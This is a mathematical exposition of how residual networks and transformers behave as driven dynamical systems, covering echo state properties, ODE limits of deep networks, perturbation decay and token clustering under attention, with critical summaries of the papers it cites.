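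Programs that generate text store the vectors that attention computes from earlier tokens at each layer, and reuse them when a new token arrives. The layer weights and the stored vectors fix in advance the sequence of maps that the new token passes through. If two different prompts end in the same word at the same position, that word starts as the same vector in both but passes through different maps.

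This changes the dilemma from the previous section, where contraction removed the dependence on the past only by also removing the dependence on the input. A token can become nearly independent of its own starting vector and still carry information about the tokens before it. The example in which $u$ stays fixed while $v$ moves halfway toward it is a driven system of this kind, with $u$ as the driver.

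Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved a result of this type in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*. They study an idealized transformer in which each token is a point on a sphere, depth is continuous, the attention weights are the same throughout, and there is no MLP. The value matrix transforms the vectors that attention averages. If it is the identity, the first token does not move, and from almost all starting positions the others converge to it. The limit therefore contains no information about where the later tokens started.

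The reply works only if at least one token's dynamics do not contract. Only the layer counter drives the first token, so if that token contracts strongly, its state soon depends only on the layer. The second token then receives no lasting information from the first. If the second token also contracts, its state comes to depend only on the layer too, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

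The triangular structure also makes the Jacobian of the stack block triangular. Its diagonal blocks describe how each token responds to a change in its own starting vector, and they alone determine its eigenvalues. Over a few layers, however, the other blocks can matter more. Suppose two tokens have one number each. At each layer, a small change in either number halves, and a change in the first also adds four times its size to the second. A unit change in the first token then changes the second by 4 after one layer, 4 after two, 3 after three, and about 0.02 after 12. This initial growth cannot be predicted from the diagonal entries alone, which are ½ at every layer.

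### Input sequences as the driver of a recurrent network

The theory of driven systems has seen most of its use in machine learning with recurrent networks, which receive a new input at every step. Write

$$x_{k+1} = G(u_{k+1}, x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the network's state and $u_k$ the input. The weights stay the same, and the map changes only because the input does. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, treat the whole input sequence as the driver, extending without end into the past and future, with the shift by one step as $\theta$. A common choice of $G$, leaving out feedback from the output, is

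$$G(u, x) = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha \tanh(Wx + W_{\text{in}}u), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps every component of the state between $-1$ and $1$, so if the inputs are bounded, both the states and the driver lie in compact spaces. A residual layer lacks the factor $1 - \alpha$, which shrinks the old state before the network adds to it.

Jaeger introduced the echo state property in 2001 for networks of this type whose recurrent weights keep their random initial values while training adjusts only the output layer, a method known as reservoir computing. Ceni and colleagues use a version in which a network has the property for a given input sequence if exactly one entire orbit exists. They prove that this orbit is then the pullback attractor. If the attractor contained a second state at some step, one could trace that state back through every earlier step, producing a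 second entire orbit.

When the attractor is a single point, the current state is a function of the input history alone. The linear equation $x_{n+1} = a x_n + b_n$ from the previous section is an example, with $b_n$ as the input. Fadera (2025), in *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks*, constructs this function for maps that contract in $x$ by a fixed factor $\mu < 1$. He starts with any continuous function from input sequences to states and updates it by running the network for one step. Each update multiplies the distance between any two such functions by at most $\mu$, so repeated updates converge to a unique function, whose values give the attractor.

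The echo state property for one input sequence does not guarantee forward attraction. Ceni and colleagues show this with a version of the previous section's example in which the factor $\lambda_n$ switches at step 0. In that version, 0 is the only entire orbit, so the echo state property holds, but 0 is not forward attracting.

However, if the property holds for all input sequences with values in a given compact set, Jaeger showed that the unique orbit also attracts forward. A compact driver offers this kind of gain. The switching example does not contradict this result, because the base that contains the switching sequence also contains, as a limit of its shifts, the sequence that has the larger factor at all times. For that sequence the network has three fixed points, so the property fails.

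### How many responses one input allows

A recurrent network that must remember something indefinitely cannot have the echo state property, because its state has to depend on more than the recent input. Ceni and colleagues mention addition modulo $N$, where the correct running total depends on the initial number as well as the later inputs. They therefore count stable responses instead of requiring a single one.

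They call an entire orbit uniformly attracting if it has a neighborhood at each step whose states all converge to it, at a speed that does not depend on the starting step. Such an orbit attracts nearby states in both the forward and the pullback sense. The echo index of an input sequence is $n$ if there are $n$ such orbits, they always stay at least some fixed distance apart, and their neighborhoods can cover all but an arbitrarily small volume of the state space. If no $n$ meets these conditions, the index is indefinite.

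Neither an echo index of 1 nor the echo state property implies the other. In the switching example, the property holds but the index is indefinite. A network can also have an index of 1 without the property if one response attracts almost all states and there are other entire orbits that attract only a set of zero volume.

The main tool for finding these orbits is a contraction theorem. Suppose that, for every input, the map sends a convex, compact set $Q$ into itself and multiplies distances in $Q$ by at most $\mu < 1$. Then $Q$ contains exactly one entire orbit for each input sequence, and that orbit is uniformly attracting if it stays in the interior of $Q$. Ceni and colleagues apply this to a network of two neurons that switches at random between two inputs. Both maps contract distances in an upper and a lower region and keep states within each region, so every sequence of the two inputs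 has at least two stable responses.

Convergence can take a very long time between the regions. In one simulation, two trajectories started $10^{-11}$ apart near the boundary and practically coincided for about 230 steps before going to different responses. A 100-step run would have ended with both still near the boundary.

The number of responses can also depend on the input while the weights stay fixed. Ceni and colleagues study the one-neuron network

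$$x_{k+1} = \tanh(1.01\, x_k + w u_{k+1})$$

with random inputs between $-1$ and 1. Without input, the state settles near 0.17 or $-0.17$. For $w = 0.0006$, the simulated network kept two stable responses, in line with a calculated threshold of about 0.0007 below which no input can merge them. For $w = 0.01$ all ten starting states converged to a single response that jumped between the neighborhoods of the two old fixed points, and for $w = 0.05$ to one that wandered around 0.

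Large inputs generally produce a single response because they push the hyperbolic tangent to where it is almost flat, so the map contracts everywhere. The exceptions are inputs whose weighted components nearly cancel at some neuron.

The one-neuron network also shows that differences between states can persist through a short computation. Near its fixed points without input, a difference between two states shrinks by only 2% per step, so 79% of it remains after 12 steps and 14% after 100. The echo index is the same whether differences shrink by 2% or by half per step, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of stack described in the first section.

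Ceni and colleagues trained a larger network, with 500 neurons, to pass on one of two signals depending on whether the last control pulse meant "on" or "off". The pulses arrived about once every 100 steps. After training, they turned the pulses off and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for each context. This suggests an echo index of 2 but does not prove it.

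A finite stretch of inputs does not determine the echo index. Ceni and colleagues show this with a construction much like the invented past of the previous section. Take any bounded input sequence, keep a window of it around step 0, and replace everything outside the window with large inputs. If every neuron receives some input, the maps outside the window contract the whole state space, so the echo index is 1 whatever happens inside. They note that a similar argument can make the index indefinite. With a long enough window, the altered sequence is arbitrarily close to the original in the distance that discounts remote steps. They suggest measuring distance by the largest difference at any step instead, which rules out such changes.

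Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, note that earlier results on the echo index relied on contraction. Without assuming contraction, they prove that for generic inputs the number of solutions is stable and the influence of remote inputs fades. "Generic" is meant in the topological sense here. Fadera recalls that a generic subset of the interval from 0 to 1 can have total length zero, so a random input could miss such a set with probability one.

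### The dimension of the set of responses

If the state is a function of the input history, a simple input should produce a simple set of states, even in a network with many neurons. Fadera makes this precise with the box-counting dimension. If covering a set with balls of radius $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ of them as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the set has dimension $d$. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of input sequences with finite dimension, $A_u$ the attractor for the input sequence $u$, and $\mathcal{H}$ the union of these attractors. A theorem of Vishik and Chepyzhov, which applies to smooth enough networks, gives

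$$\dim \mathcal{H} \le \sup_{u \in \mathcal{V}} \dim A_u + \dim \mathcal{V}.$$

With the echo state property, every $A_u$ is a single point, with dimension 0, so the set of states has at most the dimension of the set of inputs. If the inputs are trajectories of an invertible system on a set $U$, and neither the system nor its inverse stretches distances by more than a fixed factor, the bound becomes $\dim U$. The states of a 500-neuron network driven by a three-variable system then lie in a set of dimension at most 3.

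Unrestricted inputs have the opposite effect. Fadera proves that if the network contracts, the input values can vary freely in some open region and a rank condition holds, then periodic inputs with a long enough period already produce a set of responses that contains an open set. Its dimension is the number of neurons. In his experiments, networks with 5, 10 and 15 neurons gave estimates of about 4.4, 9.1 and 13.3. (The text and the table of results disagree about the periods he used.)

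Fadera tested the upper bound with inputs from the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard chaotic systems with estimated dimensions of 2.08 and 1.85. He scaled the recurrent weights so that their largest singular value, which limits how much they can stretch a vector, was between 0 and 1.5. For most values above 1, the estimated dimension of the states exceeded the bound. Fadera suspects that these networks had lost the echo state property, which the theorem assumes. For values below 1, the estimates agreed with the bound, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he estimated a different dimension, which can never exceed the box-counting dimension.

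The preprint's publication history is also a reason for some caution. Fadera withdrew the third version on 24 November 2025, citing issues with clarity and notation, and submitted a fourth the next day. The new lower bound depends more on the preprint's own proofs than the general upper bound does, because the upper bound relies on an older theorem of Vishik and Chepyzhov.

These experiments ran for 4,000 steps, and Fadera used only the last 200 so that the starting state would no longer matter. A transformer doesn't have enough layers to discard a comparable number.

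### When the input is the starting state

In a recurrent network, losing the starting state is harmless or even desirable, because the information arrives through the driver. But a feedforward stack receives its input as the starting state. If we treat the weights as the driver, the echo state property would mean that the output eventually depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt.

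A larger echo index would let the stack preserve a choice among finitely many alternatives, like the sign of the starting value in the previous section's last example, but not a continuous quantity. In the example with $u$ and $v$, every value of $u$ has its own entire orbit, and none of these orbits attracts a whole neighborhood. The echo index is therefore indefinite, even though the stack behaves in an orderly way, copying $u$ into $v$.

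One can also build a feedforward network that receives its input at every layer. Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018) did so in *NAIS-Net*, whose name stands for "non-autonomous input-output stable network". Within a block, the update is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h \tanh(Ax_k + Bu + c),$$

where $u$ is the input to the block and $h$ a step size. The weights $A$, $B$ and $c$ are the same at every step. Ciccone and colleagues call the system non-autonomous because $u$ acts on it from outside, a usage from control theory. In the sense of the first section, the block is autonomous once $u$ is fixed, since it applies the same map each time.

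As a skew product, the block has the simplest possible driver, a constant $u$. Ciccone and colleagues constrain $A$ so that, for each $u$, all starting states converge to a single equilibrium. This equilibrium depends on $u$, so the output still depends on the input after the effect of the starting state fades, and running the block for more steps only brings the output closer to the equilibrium. A standard transformer receives the prompt only once, as the initial token vectors, so any information that a layer removes from all of them is unavailable to later layers.

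## Infinite-depth limits and time-dependent differential equations

The number of layers can go to infinity in two ways, and the results have little in common. In the long-stack limit, one keeps adding layers without scaling down their corrections. In the small-step limit, one also divides every correction by the number of layers $L$, so that the total change over the stack stays roughly constant. Forward attractors describe behavior in the long-stack limit, and pullback attractors describe behavior when the layers are added before the first layer instead of after the last. The differential equations of Weinan E and of Haber and Ruthotto come from the small-step limit.

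Suppose every layer has the correction $-x/2$. The share of a starting difference that survives the stack depends on which limit we take.

| Layers | Full-size corrections, $-x/2$ | Small steps, $-x/(2L)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02% | 60.0% |
| 100 | less than $10^{-28}$% | 60.6% |
| Limit | 0 | 60.7% |

With small steps, the stack approaches the solution of $dx/ds = -x/2$ from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$. Adding layers approximates this solution more closely but does not extend it past $s = 1$. The point 0 would attract every state if the equation ran forever, but at $s = 1$ most of the initial difference between states remains.

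More generally, suppose the rates of change at any two states differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the states. Then the distance between any two solutions at $s = 1$ is at least $e^{-K}$ times their starting distance. Convergence to such an equation therefore does not give a network an attractor. Steps of size $T/L$ lead to the interval $[0, T]$ instead, but $T$ stays fixed as $L$ grows. Running the equation past $T$ would require weights for later times, which training never set.

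### Conditions for the small-step limit

Let layer $l$ have weights $w_l$ and add a correction scaled by $1/L$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{1}{L} f(x_l, w_l).$$

The standard result assumes that the weights are samples $w_l = w(l/L)$ of one function $w$ on $[0, 1]$, and that $w$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it never changes faster than some fixed rate. Neighboring layers then differ by an amount of order $1/L$. If $f$ is regular enough, the network converges to

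$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f\big(x(s), w(s)\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This equation is non-autonomous unless $w$ is constant. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, prove that the outputs of the network and the equation differ by at most $C/L$, with the same constant $C$ at every depth. (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation.)

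The factor $1/L$ is a restriction only when the same bounds on $f$ and $w$ have to hold at every depth $L$. For any fixed $L$, larger weights can compensate for it.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bound the distance between a given network and an equation that interpolates between its layers. If the layers change abruptly, this bound need not shrink with depth. In one of their examples, the weights alternate between 1 and $-1$, and each of the $L$ layers adds the square of its weight divided by $L$, so the whole network adds 1. If the equation interpolates linearly between these weights, its weight passes through zero between layers, so it adds only 1/3 in total.

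Interpolating the corrections instead of the weights removes the error in this example, since every correction is the same. Smooth weights are therefore sufficient for the limit to be a differential equation, but not necessary. Corrections that jump between layers can also have a simple small-step limit. In Pötzsche's example from the first section, the correction is $-x/2 + b_k$, with $b_k$ alternating between 1 and $-1$. When the corrections are scaled by $1/L$, the effects of neighboring $b_k$ nearly cancel, and the limit is $dx/ds = -x/2$.

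Corrections from independent random weights also cancel. A sum of $L$ independent corrections with mean zero and size $1/L$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{L}$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. Keeping the randomness in the limit requires scaling by $1/\sqrt{L}$ instead. For that scaling, *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) derives a stochastic differential equation, which includes a noise term.

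### Tests on trained networks

A theorist can choose the scaling and the weight function, but in practice training determines both. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many depths and measured how the weights changed with the depth $L$. They found three patterns, none of which matched the standard assumptions.

The first networks used the hyperbolic tangent and had up to L = 10,321 layers. Their weights varied smoothly with depth. On synthetic data, however, the factor in front of each correction shrank like $L^{-0.7}$ and the weights inside the hyperbolic tangent like $L^{-0.3}$. Each correction is then of order $1/L$, but the inputs to the hyperbolic tangent shrink as $L$ grows, and the function is almost linear near zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the small-step limit under such scaling exists but is a linear differential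 equation.

In networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the weights instead combined a smooth trend with noise that did not disappear as depth grew. When Cohen and colleagues removed this noise from networks trained on the synthetic data, the training loss rose about tenfold, so the noise contributed to the computation.

They also trained convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, with between 8 and 121 residual corrections. The largest weights barely shrank as the networks got deeper. This suggested that a limited number of weights keep their full size at any depth, which rules out a continuous limit, whether ordinary or stochastic. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) likewise concludes that the limit can be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither.

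Sander and colleagues tested the size of a network's steps by running its layers backwards, recovering each state approximately by subtracting the correction computed at the next state. The error is of order $1/L$ if the corrections and their slopes stay bounded as the depth $L$ grows, whether or not the weights are smooth. They then used the recovered states to train ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection. Training failed when they applied the method to a stage of 23 blocks, because the approximation was too coarse at that depth.

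It did work in much deeper networks that began with the same weights in every block of a stage. Sander and colleagues then let the weights differ between blocks during further training, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.1% to 75.1%, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary ResNet-101.

The starting weights matter a great deal. Marion and colleagues study networks with the $1/L$ factor, a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function between the weight matrices) and weights that start out smooth across depth. They prove that training such a network for any fixed time keeps the weights of neighboring layers within $K/L$ of each other. Their bound on $K$ grows exponentially with training time, although $K$ grew much more slowly in their experiments. Another theorem covers unlimited training time when the network is wide enough.

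Ordinary training draws each layer's initial weights independently, which violates the assumption about initialization. Marion and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare this initialization with one that satisfies the assumption, testing both ReLU and GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in all layers | 79.9% | Yes |
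| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in all layers | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

They judged smoothness by eye, from plots of a few randomly chosen weights. The only smooth network in this comparison was the least accurate. With independent initialization, the trained weights were rough for either activation function.

This evidence is incomplete because plots of weights can look rough even when the corrections vary smoothly from layer to layer. Reordering an MLP's hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change its output. Two layers could therefore compute nearly the same correction with their neurons in different orders, and a plot of any single weight would then jump between them. Initializing the layers independently does not put their neurons in matching order. Comparing the layers' corrections on the same states would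 avoid this problem.

In *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, Huang, Sun and Wu (2026) relax the earlier condition on the weights, requiring only that they be a continuous function of depth with a square-integrable derivative. This permits very steep changes at isolated depths, but no jumps. The leading term of their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data does not depend on the number of layers, so the bound carries over from the network to the differential equation. They assume this regularity of the weights rather than deriving it from training.

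*A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an equation over a fixed time interval in which attention is an integral over tokens and normalization is a projection onto vectors with a given mean and variance. Solving the equation one term at a time reproduces the original transformer encoder exactly. The equation's weights depend on time, and a smooth function of time can pass through any finite list of matrices. The correspondence therefore holds for any trained weights and does not imply that neighboring layers resemble each other.

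### A transformer with continuous weights

One can also build the smoothness in. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, did this for language models with a design they call DiffEqFormer. The vector $x_i(t)$ of token $i$ obeys

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \text{attention}_t(x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_n) + \text{MLP}_t(x_i),$$

where both terms act on the same state instead of acting one after the other. All the weights are functions of the continuous layer index $t$.

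A small auxiliary network generates each weight matrix from $t$. It first turns $t$ into a vector containing $t$ and sines and cosines of multiples of $t$. A two-layer network maps this vector to another of length $d_{\text{emb}}$, and a linear map turns the result into a matrix of the required shape. Up to a constant term, each weight matrix is therefore a linear combination of $d_{\text{emb}}$ fixed matrices, with coefficients that vary with $t$. Training adjusts the auxiliary networks, and a solver with a fixed step size evaluates the weights at one value of $t$ per layer.

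The results were slightly better than those of ordinary transformers of the same depth and width. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures error in predicting the next token, so lower values are better.

| Configuration | Layers | Ordinary transformer | DiffEqFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 12 | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium | 24 | 17.85 | 17.67 |
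| GPT-large | 36 | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 16 | 10.17 | 9.68 |

On the smaller WikiText-103 collection, the 12-layer models were nearly tied at 22.84 and 22.87, while a model that used one set of weights for all layers did worse, at 36.27. Most differences on standard language tasks were small, and the clearest gains were in predicting the last word of a passage.

DiffEqFormer's advantage at the GPT-large size depended on an optimizer setting. With a common default, it scored 15.89, worse than the ordinary model. Tong and colleagues changed the setting for DiffEqFormer and kept the default for GPT, which performed better with the default. The comparison also does not equalize the number of trained parameters. Among the values of $d_{\text{emb}}$ tested, a fairly large one, 144, gave the best results on OpenWebText. A linear map from 144 numbers to a matrix has 144 coefficients for each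 matrix entry, whereas 36 separate layers have 36 parameters for each entry.

Tong and colleagues then examined how the trained weights changed with depth. Each attention head, one of several that run in parallel, has a query-key matrix that determines which tokens attend to which and an output-value matrix that determines what information is passed between them. The eigenvalues of both matrices tended to grow in magnitude with depth and peaked near the last layers. Many heads in those layers had mostly positive output-value eigenvalues, which Tong and colleagues associate with copying information between tokens.

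They argue that large query-key eigenvalues make the attention scores vary more, so a few tokens receive most of the weight. Their variance formula uses squared eigenvalues, which is correct for symmetric matrices. For general matrices, it should use squared singular values.

A simulation of 40 points in three dimensions, under attention alone and over 200 small steps, tested how weights that grow with time affect the tokens. The points clustered when the weights stayed constant, in line with theorems about shared weights, but not when the weights grew faster than linearly with time. The simulation does not isolate the effect of growth, because all the weight functions had the same maximum, so those that started at zero also had less total strength. For growth with the fourth power of time, the average size of the value matrix was one fifth of that in the constant case. Weaker attention could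 therefore explain some of the missing clusters.

The sensitivity analysis was meant to show how a change in an input token $i$ affects an output token $j$. Let $J_{ij}(t)$ be the derivative of token $j$'s rate of change with respect to token $i$. Tong and colleagues solve

$$\frac{dY_{ij}}{dt} = J_{ij}(t)\, Y_{ij}, \qquad Y_{ij}(0) = \text{identity},$$

and compute from $Y_{ij}$ a Lyapunov exponent, the exponential rate at which small differences grow. In an article about the band BIGBANG, for example, the band's name received a high value for the prediction "its".

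This equation includes only the direct influence of token $i$ on token $j$. The true response also includes influence through other tokens, and for two different tokens it starts at zero, not at the identity. Suppose token 1 influences token 2 and token 2 influences token 3, but token 3 does not attend directly to token 1. Then $J_{13}$ is zero, so $Y_{13}$ stays at the identity and the exponent is zero, even though a change in token 1 reaches token 3. The values may still help explain particular predictions, but they do not measure how the whole network responds to a perturbation.

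### Why the findings do not transfer by themselves

The eigenvalues of DiffEqFormer change gradually with depth because its weights are continuous functions of $t$, and eigenvalues depend continuously on a matrix. This would be true however the model was trained, but training did determine that the eigenvalues grow. Tong and colleagues found no clear pattern across the layers of ordinary transformers. Reordering neurons cannot explain that difference, since it does not affect the eigenvalues of a head's query-key matrix. However, the order of the heads is arbitrary in each layer, so following "the same" head through an ordinary network has no clear meaning.

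Models with similar perplexity can have different internal dynamics. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with ReLU, a shared starting point and nearly equal accuracy also did not guarantee smooth weights. Findings about DiffEqFormer are therefore hypotheses about ordinary transformers, which need to be tested on those transformers' own layers.

A continuous weight function does not guarantee that 12 or 36 steps follow the differential equation closely, because the function can change a lot between two evaluations. A direct test would be to double the number of steps without retraining and see whether the output stays nearly the same. Tong and colleagues pretrained a model with 18 steps and ran it with 9, 12 or 24, but they report its performance after fine-tuning, which can recover performance lost by changing the step size.

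### When do perturbations decay across layers?

*Flowing Through Layers* makes a more specific claim about stability. *Flowing Through Layers* (2025) treats a transformer as $N$ steps of size $1/N$ that all use the same function $f$, which leads to an autonomous equation on $[0, 1]$. Suppose that, for all states $x$ and $y$,

$$\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y \rangle \le \lambda \|x - y\|^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a one-sided Lipschitz constant. It limits how fast two states can move apart, and if it is negative, they must approach each other. To see why, let $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ be two solutions. The derivative of $\|x - y\|^2$ is twice the left-hand side, so

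$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le e^{\lambda t}\, \|x(0) - y(0)\|.$$

The claim is correct for the equation, and it does not require a shared $f$. If $\lambda$ varies with time, its integral replaces $\lambda t$, and contraction at some depths can offset expansion at others. But the equation ends at $t = 1$, so with $\lambda = -1$ the bound allows up to 37% of a perturbation to remain at the output, however many layers the network has. To guarantee that no more than 1% remains, $\lambda$ must be about $-4.6$.

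For actual layers, the sign of $\lambda$ is not enough. If $f$ stretches distances by at most $K$, a step of size $h$ satisfies

$$\|x + hf(x) - y - hf(y)\|^2 \le \big(1 + 2h\lambda + h^2K^2\big)\|x - y\|^2.$$

The last term comes from overshooting, and the bound guarantees contraction only if $h < -2\lambda/K^2$. For example, $f(x) = -3x$ has $\lambda = -3$. With 12 steps of size 1/12, each step shrinks distances by a quarter, but a single step of size 1 maps $x$ to $x - 3x = -2x$, which doubles them. Trained layers take steps of size 1, so a negative $\lambda$ does not guarantee that they contract.

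Pre-norm transformers, where attention and the MLP receive normalized inputs, cannot satisfy the condition. If all the token vectors of a state $x$ are doubled, normalization removes the factor of 2, so $f(2x) = f(x)$, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the pair $x$ and $2x$, the left-hand side of the condition is therefore zero and the right-hand side is $\lambda\|x\|^2$, so $\lambda$ cannot be negative.

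Even with the tiny constant, the condition cannot hold over the whole state space with a negative $\lambda$. As explained in the section on pullback attractors, the length of a pre-norm correction never exceeds some bound $b$, so two corrections differ by at most $2b$. A negative $\lambda$ requires them to differ by at least $|\lambda|\,\|x - y\|$, which grows without limit as $x$ and $y$ move apart.

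The overall length of the state vector arguably matters little, because pre-norm models usually normalize once more before the final readout. The claim could then be defended by requiring contraction only in the directions that affect the output, and only near states that real prompts produce. This condition is reasonable but weaker than the theorem's, and checking whether a trained model meets it requires measuring its Jacobians.

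Other designs enforce stability from the start. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) restricts the step sizes so that no layer increases the distance between two values of a token's vector, provided the distribution of tokens that the token attends to stays fixed. For attention, the permitted step size depends on the region that contains the inputs. Under these conditions, perturbations cannot grow, though they need not decay. Ordinary training does not restrict the layers in this way.

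## Convergence of tokens under attention weights that change with depth

The earlier sections covered whether the states of two runs of the same stack become equal. With attention, we can also ask whether the vectors of different tokens within a single run become equal. Either kind of convergence can occur without the other. For example, if all the tokens in each prompt end at one point, but that point differs between prompts, the output still depends on the input.

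If all tokens have the same vector, attention gives each of them the same correction, because an average of identical vectors doesn't depend on the attention weights. The MLP and normalization also treat all tokens alike, so the tokens stay identical through every layer, even if each layer has its own weights. The states with identical tokens therefore form an invariant set shared by all layers, although layers with different weights generally have no common fixed point, as the first section explained. We still need to know whether this set attracts other states, and how quickly.

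### Clustering when the weights stay the same

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles on a sphere. Each token $x_i$ is a vector of length 1 with $d$ components, there are $n$ tokens, and depth is a continuous time $t$. The tokens move according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n a_{ij}\, V x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

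The query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine the attention weight $a_{ij}$ of token $j$ in the average for token $i$, and $V$ is the value matrix. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the component of the average along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere and plays the role of normalization. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens receive equal weight, and at large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the best match. If $V$ is the identity, each token moves toward a weighted average of all tokens.

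The strongest theorem assumes that all three matrices are the identity at every depth. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting configuration then converges to a single point, for any $\beta$ and any number of tokens. The proof uses an energy, the sum of $e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}$ over all pairs, which never decreases as the tokens move. Whenever the tokens are not all at the same point, some small move increases the energy, so only exceptional starting configurations come to rest with tokens at different points.

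Under a second theorem, the tokens converge to one point exponentially fast for any fixed $Q$ and $K$, provided that $V$ is the identity and all tokens start in the same open hemisphere. The hemisphere condition is mild in high dimensions. By Wendel's formula, 1,000 random tokens in 768 dimensions satisfy it with probability extremely close to 1, and the probability falls to one half at 1,536 tokens.

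The proof guarantees only a slow rate of convergence, $1/(2ne^{2\beta})$ when $Q$ and $K$ equal the identity. For 1,000 tokens and $\beta = 1$, a reduction by a factor of $e$ could take about 15,000 units of time. If one layer counts as one unit, this bound is of almost no use for a real stack, although actual convergence can be far faster.

Without the normalization, the tokens can approach other limits. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) shows that the shape the tokens approach depends on the eigenvalues of $V$ and that the clusters' locations depend on the initial tokens. The limit can therefore carry information about the prompt. This result also assumes that the weights do not change with depth.

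ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it can be compared directly with the theorems. Geshkovski and colleagues passed one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through a trained ALBERT model and plotted the inner products between token vectors. By layer 24, the last, many more inner products were close to 1 than at the start. Running the same block up to layer 48 increased the clustering further. The experiment used only one prompt, but the trained model includes the MLPs that the theorems omit.

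### Two tokens with a changing mixing strength

Two tokens are enough to show how changing weights affect convergence. Suppose layer $l$ moves each token a fraction $a_l$ of the way toward the other:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l(y_l - x_l), \qquad y_{l+1} = y_l + a_l(x_l - y_l),$$

with $0 \le a_l < 1/2$. The sum $x_l + y_l$ never changes, and each layer multiplies the difference by $1 - 2a_l$. After $L$ layers, the share of the initial difference that remains is

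$$\prod_{l=0}^{L-1} (1 - 2a_l) \le e^{-2(a_0 + \cdots + a_{L-1})}.$$

The product tends to zero exactly when the sum of the $a_l$ is infinite. If the pull weakens too quickly, the tokens can fail to merge even though every layer pulls them together.

| Mixing strength $a_l$ | Do the tokens merge in the limit? | Difference left after 12 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25/(l+1)^2$ | No, about 36% remains | 37% | 36% |
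| $0.25/(l+1)$ | Yes | 16% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 in the first 12 layers, then 0 | No | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The last row fails the test for merging but brings the tokens closest together at both depths. For a real network, which has finitely many layers, the useful quantity is the sum of $a_l$ over those layers. A sum of 2.3 leaves at most 1% of the difference between tokens, which for 12 layers means an average $a_l$ of about 0.19.

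### Many tokens and changing attention

The argument extends to any number of tokens if each layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all of them, with the token's own skip connection counted in the weights. For any two tokens, the overlap $s$ between their weights is the sum, over all source tokens, of the smaller of the two weights. The overlapping parts of the two averages cancel in the difference, which leaves $1 - s$ times the difference between two averages of the old tokens. The distance between the two new tokens is therefore at most $1 - s$ times the largest distance between old tokens.

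Let $s_l$ be the smallest overlap between any two tokens in layer $l$. The largest distance between tokens after $L$ layers is then at most $(1 - s_0)(1 - s_1)\cdots(1 - s_{L-1})$ times its initial value, and all tokens merge if the $s_l$ sum to infinity. For two tokens with $a_l$ below 1/2, the overlap is $2a_l$, which gives the previous result. The bound holds even if neighboring layers have completely different weights. Farid cites a related 2023 analysis by Wu and colleagues, which treated attention-based graph networks as time-varying systems and found that their vectors also become alike.

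The sphere model permits a similar argument when $V$ is the identity but $Q$ and $K$ change with depth. Suppose no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest inner product between any two of them. If tokens $i$ and $j$ form that pair, the derivative of their inner product is the sum over $k$ of

$$a_{ik}\big(\langle x_k, x_j\rangle - \gamma\,\langle x_i, x_k\rangle\big)$$

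and the same terms with $i$ and $j$ exchanged. None of these terms is negative, because $\langle x_k, x_j\rangle$ is at least $\gamma$ and $\langle x_i, x_k\rangle$ is at most 1. The terms in which $i$ and $j$ attend directly to each other add up to $(a_{ij} + a_{ji})(1 - \gamma^2)$. So if every attention weight at depth $t$ is at least $c(t)$,

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \ge 2c(t)\,(1 - \gamma^2), \qquad \gamma(t) \ge \tanh\Big(2\int_0^t c(r)\, dr\Big).$$

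The tokens merge if the integral of $c$ diverges. If $Q$ and $K$ stay within some fixed bound, the attention weights cannot fall below a positive constant, so the integral diverges and the tokens merge. With causal attention, only the later token of a pair attends to the other, which halves the guaranteed rate.

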